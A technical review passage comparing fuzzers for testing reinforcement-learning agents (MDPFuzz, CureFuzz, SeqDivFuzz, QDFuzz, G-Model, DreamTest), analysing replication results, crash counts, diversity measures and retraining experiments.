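Both fuzzers beat random testing in every environment except Lunar Lander, where all three methods tied. The search therefore helps find failures, but the density term did not increase the number found in any environment.

Each method ran the same number of tests, so slow coverage calculations cannot explain this result. A comparison at equal running time would have been even less favorable to coverage guidance, because the density term more than doubled the total running time in every environment except CARLA, where the simulator takes up most of the time. Faster hardware or a better implementation could reduce this overhead, but the guidance would still bring no gain.

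The equal-test result also weakens one explanation for the original findings. If Pang and colleagues did use baselines that calculated the density without using it, both versions would have run at about the same speed. This would remove the ablated version's speed advantage but would not explain why it performed worse.

### Why density guidance might find fewer failures

Keeping more mutants can make a search worse. Suppose the corpus contains 100 states that the fuzzer kept for their low reward, and 2% of their mutants crash. The density rule then adds 300 states whose mutants crash 0.5% of the time. If all the states have similar sensitivities, the crash rate falls from 2% to 0.9%, because the fuzzer runs three quarters of its tests on mutants of the added states.

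A good density rule would add only the few states that led somewhere new. But Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most density values were close to either zero or infinity. If nearly all are close to zero, the fuzzer keeps almost every mutant. If nearly all are infinite, the rule never applies, and MDPFuzz keeps the same mutants as the ablated version but runs more slowly. This could explain some of the ties, but confirming it would require the density values for each environment.

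Keeping a mutant also requires an extra run to measure its sensitivity. If those runs counted towards the 5,000 tests, a fuzzer that kept everything would have tried about half as many mutants as one that kept almost nothing. That could explain the 33% difference in CARLA, but probably not all of the 175% difference in ACAS Xu.

Mazouni and Gotlieb checked whether poor settings were to blame. Changing τ from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference, as one would expect for such extreme values. They then tried five cluster counts, from 6 to 14, with each of four values of γ. No combination was best overall, and most did about equally well. In a few environments, smaller values did slightly better.

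All four values of γ were higher than the original 0.01, though, so they made the mixtures forget faster. With γ = 0.05, a single trajectory of 100 states shrinks earlier contributions to 0.6% of their size. The search therefore did not include a density model with a longer memory, which would be closer to the usual idea of coverage.

### The exceptions in CARLA and Lunar Lander

The CARLA results are the best evidence for the density term. With the original code, the ablated version ran tests about 1.5 times as fast as MDPFuzz, completing as many in 16 hours as MDPFuzz did in 24. MDPFuzz still found more crashes, so its tests must have failed more than about 1.5 times as often.

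The new implementation gave the opposite result, for at least two possible reasons. One is that the two implementations measure different things. The original code capped the factors and updated the mixtures with fewer states, so its pair mixture kept about 90% of its earlier contributions after a 100-state trajectory instead of 37%. These undocumented changes may have improved the guidance. Testing this would require adding them to the new implementation one at a time.

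The other possible reason is chance. Each CARLA result comes from three runs per version, and the simulator has randomness that testers cannot fully control. Because of the replication, Kang and colleagues used an updated MDPFuzz in their 2026 benchmark. They found that its crash count in CARLA had a standard deviation of 55% of the mean. If the counts varied that much here, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 45% of the mean. A 33% lead could then easily be due to chance, and MDPFuzz's earlier win might be too.

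The tie in Lunar Lander raises doubts about the rest of the fuzzer. The input is just the horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft at the start, so Mazouni and Gotlieb could map the failures by testing 4 million evenly spaced inputs. The failures were concentrated in certain regions, yet neither fuzzer benefited from this. Mazouni and Gotlieb had suspected that the failures would be spread evenly, which would have left a guided search nothing to exploit.

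One reason may be that only about 0.5% of inputs fail. In 5,000 random tests that gives about 25 failures, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a modest advantage would be hard to detect. The algorithm also never returns a crashing input to the corpus, so when it finds a failure in a dense region, it cannot mutate that input to find the failures around it. The experiment with MAP-Elites showed that a guided search can do better on this task.

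### How far the result extends

The replication is strong evidence against MDPFuzz's coverage measure. It is weaker evidence about other measures of novelty in trajectories, such as a grid over a few chosen variables or the prediction error of a small network, which He and colleagues used in place of the density. Mazouni and Gotlieb advise against MDPFuzz's coverage model but say more research is needed before extending the conclusion to coverage guidance in general.

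The replication also lacks a long run in which the versions with and without density guidance execute the same number of tests. Such a run would show whether the guidance helps once the easy failures are gone. The runs that matched the number of tests were short. In the original ACAS Xu experiment, density guidance helped only after four hours, by which time the fuzzer had probably tried more than 50,000 mutants, over ten times the limit in the replication's short runs. The 12-hour runs with the original code lasted long enough, but the ablated version ran more tests in them.

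The new implementation may also not match the original algorithm exactly. In the pseudocode in Pang and colleagues' preprint, MDPFuzz updates the mixtures with every low-density trajectory, including crashes. In the replication's pseudocode, it updates them with every mutant it keeps, including those kept only for their low reward, but never with crashes. The effect is probably small compared with the differences in ACAS Xu.

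Pang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their side of the dispute is known mainly from emails that Mazouni and Gotlieb cite. In those emails, Pang and colleagues confirmed the original settings and the two hours of sampling, and said they had changed the code after the study for testing and debugging.

The replication verified that the fuzzer finds failures with or without the density strategy, and concluded that the strategy is not needed. The later paper *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* inaccurately cites it as having verified that the strategy is effective but time-consuming.

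Both studies compare numbers of failures, but coverage is supposed to help most with finding different kinds of failure. When He and colleagues divided the state space into a grid, the 183 crashes that MDPFuzz found in ACAS Xu fell into only nine cells on average, even with 100 intervals per variable. The ablated version's 175% lead in the same environment could therefore consist largely of variations on a few crashes.

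Mazouni and Gotlieb projected the failing inputs onto two dimensions to see where the failures lay. In four of the seven environments, the three methods found similar spreads of failures. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found widely scattered failures, while both fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters. If the density term had been widening the search as intended, MDPFuzz's failures should have been more scattered. However, the projections are only a rough guide, especially in CARLA, where each input has 406 numbers. In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues later argued that policy testing should look for diverse failures as well as many.

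## Comparisons of fuzzers for reinforcement-learning agents

Comparing different fuzzers is a weaker test of coverage than an ablation, because the fuzzers differ in many ways at once. It does show how coverage and other novelty signals perform against the alternatives a tester could choose. The broadest comparison so far is the 2026 benchmark by Kang and colleagues, who gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each on MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA, and repeated every run five times. The fuzzers were:

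- MDPFuzz, in an "updated version".
- CureFuzz, which favours trajectories that a small neural network predicts poorly.
- SeqDivFuzz, which compares each trajectory with stored ones while the test is running and stops the test if it looks too familiar.
- G-Model, which trains a generative network on ordinary test inputs and then adjusts it to produce inputs whose runs end in new states.
- QDFuzz, the quality-diversity search that Mazouni and colleagues adapted to agents.

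Kang and colleagues chose well-trained agents, which failed on 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of 1,000 random starts in the three environments. They counted a crash only if a second policy completed the same task. On random starts, the second policies never failed in MountainCar or BipedalWalker and failed 2.5% of the time in CARLA. The check seems to have rejected few random failures, since random testing's crash rate in CARLA was still 6.6% after filtering. A guided fuzzer might produce more impossible scenes and have more of its crashes rejected, but the published counts include only crashes that passed the check.

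### Number of tests and crashes per test

The table gives the average number of crashes and tests for each method, with the crash rate in brackets:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 of 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 of 2,377 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 of 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 of 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 of 1,909 (15.2%) |
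| QDFuzz | 5,455 of 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 of 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 of 2,175 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 of 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 of 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 of 2,380 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 of 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 of 2,217 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 of 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 of 2,067 (3.8%) |

On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz found 83 times fewer crashes than random testing, mostly because it ran 60 times fewer tests. Its test count was low partly because it ran out of seeds within eight hours. Its crash rate per test was only 27% lower, and at that rate it would have found about 5,900 crashes if it had run as many tests as random testing. Kang and colleagues instead suggest that it found fewer crashes because state coverage has little to do with crashes.

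The signal's usefulness is easier to judge on CARLA, where a random test takes about 18 seconds, so the extra computation hardly matters. SeqDivFuzz ran 87% as many tests as random testing but found half as many crashes. Its results varied a lot between runs, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference. Stopping familiar runs could itself cause it to miss crashes, since a car may follow a familiar route until just before it crashes. On MountainCar, however, SeqDivFuzz's crash rate was a third higher than random testing's.

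MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments. Kang and colleagues attribute this largely to its speed, which helps explain its lead over the slower fuzzers. Random testing ran more tests than MDPFuzz in every environment, so MDPFuzz's lead over it came from a higher crash rate per test, 1.4 to 2.3 times that of random testing. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had an even higher crash rate and would have found the most crashes if every method had run the same number of tests.

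Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance matters more in complex environments, partly because QDFuzz rose to second place in CARLA. This ranking is unreliable because QDFuzz found only 38 more crashes there than random testing, and its average over five runs has a standard error of about 60.

### Whether MDPFuzz used coverage

The benchmark's value as evidence about coverage depends on whether the winning fuzzer measured it. Kang and colleagues adopted the updated version because of the replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb, but they do not say whether they switched coverage off. Even if they used the replication's code, coverage could have been on or off, because the code's PyPI download page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, describes functions for fuzzing both with and without the density model.

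The running times suggest that coverage guidance was switched off in the benchmark. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz took 0.12 seconds per test and random testing took 0.10, a far smaller slowdown than the density model caused in the replication. He et al., who developed CureFuzz, measured 0.97 seconds of analysis per test for the original MDPFuzz on BipedalWalker. At that speed, MDPFuzz could have analysed at most about 45,000 tests in 12 hours, an eighth of the number it ran in the benchmark.

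Kang and colleagues also describe MDPFuzz's guidance as lightweight and based on sensitivity, and contrast it with SeqDivFuzz's slow coverage calculations. Most likely, then, a fuzzer guided by reward and sensitivity, without coverage, found the most crashes. But a much faster density calculation could also explain the running times, so only the experiment's code or settings could confirm that the fuzzer ran without coverage.

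### What counts as a unique crash

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if the initial state or the trajectory differs. They argue that a car can hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions because of two different flaws, such as misjudging the distance and braking too late. This is possible, but the definition removes only exact repeats, and in a continuous space almost every mutation produces a new trajectory. In MountainCar, the fuzzers vary only the starting position, so the inputs that led to MDPFuzz's 5,861 "unique" crashes differ only in that one number.

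The number of seeds appears to have limited CureFuzz's crash count on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz started with exactly 1,000 seeds and averaged 1,000 crashes, with a relative standard deviation of 0.0%, although the number of tests varied by 2.5%. The simplest explanation is that it dropped each seed after one crash and stopped when none were left. Kang and colleagues report that it prunes seeds aggressively and stops early. The algorithm that He and colleagues published has no step for removing seeds, so the pruning must be in the code.

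CureFuzz found 140 crashes in CARLA from 100 starting seeds, so it cannot be limited to one crash per seed everywhere. However, a later experiment on BipedalWalker supports the idea that its crash count has a ceiling. Kang and colleagues ran the fuzzers on six retrained versions of the agent. MDPFuzz found between 6,763 and 11,702 crashes per version, while CureFuzz found between 785 and 804. CureFuzz's crash count is therefore a poor measure of how robust an agent is.

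Early stopping also distorts the benchmark's measure of speed, which is the area under the curve of crashes found over time. On MountainCar, CureFuzz found its 1,045 crashes within four hours. If the curve stayed level for the remaining eight hours, that period alone would add at least 8,360 crash-hours, but the published area is 943. The calculation evidently ends when the fuzzer stops, so a fuzzer that finds its crashes quickly and finishes early gets a low score.

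Another measure suggests why coverage might not help. Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz needed about one mutation per crash on MountainCar. This figure probably counts the mutations between a seed and the crashing input. It cannot mean one test per crash, since only about 1.2% of the fuzzers' tests crashed. If so, most crashes were one mutation from a seed, and the fuzzers had little use for intermediate inputs such as "bi" in the two-branch program.

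### CureFuzz and prediction error

CureFuzz measures novelty with two small neural networks that take a state as input. The first, T, has random weights that never change. The second, P, starts with different random weights and learns to reproduce T's output on the states the fuzzer visits. The novelty of a state s is the prediction error

E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

and the novelty of a trajectory is the average over its states. Suppose that after many runs around one position, T outputs 0.40 there and P outputs 0.41. The novelty is 0.0001. At a position the fuzzer has never visited, T might output 0.70 and P 0.20, giving a novelty of 0.25.

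It does not matter that T's outputs have no meaning. He and colleagues explain in their paper on Delta that a random network is still a continuous function, so similar states produce similar outputs. When P learns T's output for one state, it also becomes more accurate for nearby states. If each state had an unrelated random label instead, P could not generalise, and a state next to a familiar one would look as new as a distant one.

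This method needs no grid or stored trajectories, and the computation per state does not grow during a run. Its analysis took 0.011 seconds per test on BipedalWalker. It needs a threshold for what counts as new, and the score depends on how well P learns and on the order in which it receives the states.

CureFuzz keeps a mutant if its novelty exceeds the threshold or its reward is lower than its parent's. It chooses which seed to mutate with probability proportional to

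energy = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

where r is the reward, i is the novelty, and d is how far the final state moves after a tiny change to the start. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* used α = 5, β = 0.01 and γ = 1, following CureFuzz's code, and scaled rewards to between 0 and 1. With these values in the formula, raising the novelty from 0 to 1 increases its term only from 1 to 1.01, while the reward term can fall from 1 to 0.007. Unless novelty values are very large, novelty hardly affects which seed CureFuzz chooses and matters mainly when it decides which mutants to keep.

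He and colleagues tested CureFuzz with and without its novelty signal on the five models from the original MDPFuzz study. The table gives average crashes from 12-hour runs:

| Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty | MDPFuzz | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 295 | 46 | 120 | 158 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 181 | 53 | 86 | 113 |
| ACAS Xu | 268 | 46 | 183 | 138 |
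| Coop Navi | 85 | 29 | 52 | 185 |
| BipedalWalker | 658 | 367 | 126 | 281 |

Novelty guidance increased the number of crashes by a factor of 1.8 to 6.4. The crashes also covered more of the state space. When each variable was divided into 100 intervals, they occupied 89 cells instead of 27 for the first CARLA model, and 17 instead of 8 for ACAS Xu. This is the strongest published result in favour of novelty guidance for agents.

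This ablation result is hard to reconcile with the MDPFuzz replication, in which MDPFuzz without coverage usually did as well as the full version or better. CureFuzz without novelty is similar, since it still uses reward and sensitivity, yet it found far fewer crashes than MDPFuzz on four of the five models. Seed pruning could be one reason, because a fuzzer that removes seeds needs new ones, and the novelty rule supplies them. But running out of seeds cannot be the whole explanation, since the full CureFuzz led from the first hours. The CureFuzz evaluation did not include random testing, so it is also unclear whether the ablated version was any better than that.

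In these experiments, the fuzzers that covered more states did not always find more crashes. On BipedalWalker, G-Model covered about a sixth as much as MDPFuzz but found more than twice as many crashes. In Coop Navi, G-Model covered less than CureFuzz but found twice as many crashes, most of them with agents near the edge of the permitted area.

In the later benchmark, MDPFuzz found 12 times as many crashes as CureFuzz on BipedalWalker, whereas He and colleagues had found CureFuzz ahead by a factor of five. By then, MDPFuzz's slow density calculation had probably been removed, and CureFuzz had probably reached the maximum number of crashes it could find. On CARLA, where neither problem is apparent, CureFuzz's crash rate was about the same as that of random testing, so the CARLA results don't support CureFuzz either.

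### Different kinds of failure

Kang and colleagues also grouped each method's crashes into clusters, once by their inputs and once by the agent's behaviour. They first compressed the data into fewer dimensions. They then chose the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close each point is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. The table gives the average number of input clusters, followed by behaviour clusters:

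| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |

(The paper's text at one point gives SeqDivFuzz's 8.0 on BipedalWalker as behavioural diversity, but the table and a later passage treat it as input diversity.)

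No method does best in every comparison. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but these formed only two behaviour clusters, the fewest of any method. Random testing found about half as many crashes but three times as many clusters. SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes but came second in both kinds of diversity.

The input scores are hard to interpret, however, because inputs that form clumps score higher than evenly spread inputs, which do not separate into clusters. Random testing spreads its inputs widely but scores 2.0 in every environment, the lowest score the silhouette method can give. CureFuzz's 12 input clusters in CARLA could be 12 groups of similar mutants, each descended from a different seed.

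The behaviour clusters seem more meaningful. Kang and colleagues inspected a few BipedalWalker examples and found that robots in one cluster fell forward after losing support at low speed, while those in another fell backward.

Kang and colleagues also report almost no overlap between the initial states from which different fuzzers crashed the agent, and recommend combining fuzzers. This may be good advice, but low overlap is weak evidence for it, because even two runs of random testing would share almost no initial states when each state has 15 or 63 continuous variables. A useful control would compare the overlap between fuzzers with the overlap between repeated runs of the same fuzzer, preferably using clusters or grid cells instead of exact states.

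### Using the crashes to monitor and retrain agents

An experiment on safety monitoring gives some indirect evidence that novelty-guided fuzzers find different crashes. For BipedalWalker, Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on each fuzzer's results to distinguish the last 25 steps before a crash from 25 steps of a successful run. They then tested each classifier on every fuzzer's crashes. Accuracy ranged from 93% to 100%, and the false alarm rate was usually below 1%.

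These accuracies are high partly because about 70% of the examples were successful runs, which were easy to recognise. Most errors were missed crashes. Classifiers trained on crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz or QDFuzz had 93% to 95% accuracy on test sets containing crashes from CureFuzz, G-Model and SeqDivFuzz, which means that they missed roughly 16% to 22% of those crashes. When the two groups of methods were swapped, accuracy was 97% to nearly 100%.

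Only CureFuzz, G-Model and SeqDivFuzz explicitly seek new states or sequences, so their crashes may include kinds that the other methods rarely find. This would contradict the behaviour clusters, by which those three are the least diverse on BipedalWalker. The sample for SeqDivFuzz is also doubtful. A dataset of 3,000 sequences with 30% crashes needs 900 crashing sequences, but five runs produced only about 485, so some must have appeared more than once.

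Kang and colleagues also used the crashes to retrain the BipedalWalker agent. Each training set contained 10,000 steps from crashing runs and 90,000 from ordinary training. After the agent was retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes than before, the largest reduction for any fuzzer tested on an agent retrained with its own crashes. But MDPFuzz found 31% more crashes in that agent, and random testing found 15% more. Retraining on one fuzzer's crashes can therefore reduce the crashes that fuzzer finds while increasing the number that other methods find.

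SeqDivFuzz was the only fuzzer whose crashes, when used for retraining, reduced the number of crashes that every fuzzer found. The reductions ranged from 2% to 80%. SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes, compared with 8,952 for MDPFuzz. A small set of crashes can evidently be enough for retraining, so the fuzzer that finds the most crashes is not necessarily the most useful for repair.

The size of these gains is uncertain. With the original agent, random testing found 4,399 crashes in this experiment but 8,026 in the main one, although both lasted 12 hours. Runs in the main experiment differed by only about 1%, so the conditions must have changed. The two measures of improvement also gave conflicting results. After the agent was retrained on crashes from random testing, the same method found 8% fewer crashes, but the agent's failure rate on the fixed set of 1,000 random starts rose from 1.6%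 to 2.6%.

### Tests needed to find the first failure

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* measures how quickly a method finds a failure separately from how diverse its tests are. It measures effectiveness by the number of tests needed to find the first failure, so later failures don't affect the score. The diversity score covers all generated tests, including those that pass.

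The paper also introduces Prior Random Testing, which uses no feedback from the agent. A tester decides which starting conditions look hardest, such as a cart that starts far from the centre in Cart Pole. The method tests those conditions first, then places later tests in the largest gaps between earlier ones, one variable at a time.

The agents in this study fail on between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions:

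| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Cart Pole is the most informative case for novelty guidance because every passing test earns the same reward, so reward cannot guide the search. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz had to rely mainly on novelty, and both needed more than four times as many tests as random testing. Novelty guidance may not be the cause, because both fuzzers also started from 2,000 passing tests and made small changes to them, which may be a poor way to reach failures at the edge of the input range. Running a fuzzer that mutates the same seeds without a novelty signal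 would show which of these caused the delay.

In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failures, and random testing needed 23 times as many tests as MDPFuzz. Prior Random Testing was slower there because the failures were not quite where its designers had expected. How useful reward is for finding failures, and how accurately a tester can guess where they are, both depend on the environment.

The diversity score estimates entropy from the distance between each test and its tenth-nearest neighbour, and the fifth and twentieth neighbours were used as checks. Prior Random Testing scored highest in every environment, and random testing usually came second. But greater diversity did not always lead to an earlier failure. In Mountain Car, CureFuzz's tests were more diverse than MDPFuzz's (−0.01 versus −0.57), yet CureFuzz needed 16 times as many tests to find a failure.

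In Cart Pole, random testing needed almost eight times as many tests as Prior Random Testing. Prior Random Testing probably benefits little from spacing its tests evenly and more from starting with the hardest conditions, since adaptive random testing also spaces tests evenly but brought much smaller gains.

The study also shows that measuring coverage can be extremely slow. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 47 variables in each test input, MDPFuzz took about 553 seconds to analyse one test. Preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so the researchers switched off MDPFuzz's novelty component for that environment. Without it, MDPFuzz's result on Humanoid was almost identical to that of random testing.

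### Predicting failures before running tests

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to choose tests that the agent is likely to fail. The model is trained on records from the agent's training, so it learns how the agent acts and how the environment responds. Given a new starting configuration, it generates several predicted runs and estimates the chance of failure. Only the configurations judged most likely to cause failure are then run in the simulator.

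Each method could run 50 simulator tests. DreamTest, using its best search method in each environment, found an average of 14.5 new failures for a parking agent, 21.5 for a humanoid robot and 12.2 for a driving agent. The best competing methods, which also predicted failures, found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, but the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found 0.5 in the parking task.

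Xu and colleagues also ran MDPFuzz with and without its density model. In the parking task, the two versions found 0.5 and 0.7 failures. This is weak evidence about coverage, because 50 tests are too few for a fuzzer to build on what it finds.

To measure diversity, the study grouped the failures by behaviour and repeated the count with every number of clusters from 2 to 40. Its comparison therefore doesn't depend on a single choice of cluster number, whereas the benchmark by Kang and colleagues does. DreamTest covered the most clusters in most settings, but not for the driving agent when a genetic algorithm guided the search from known failures. In that setting, 33.0 of the 36.8 failures per run exactly repeated failures from the training records, and the other 3.8 covered an average of 1.1 clusters. When DreamTest instead ranked a fresh pool of random configurations, it found 12.2 new failures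 in 4.8 clusters.
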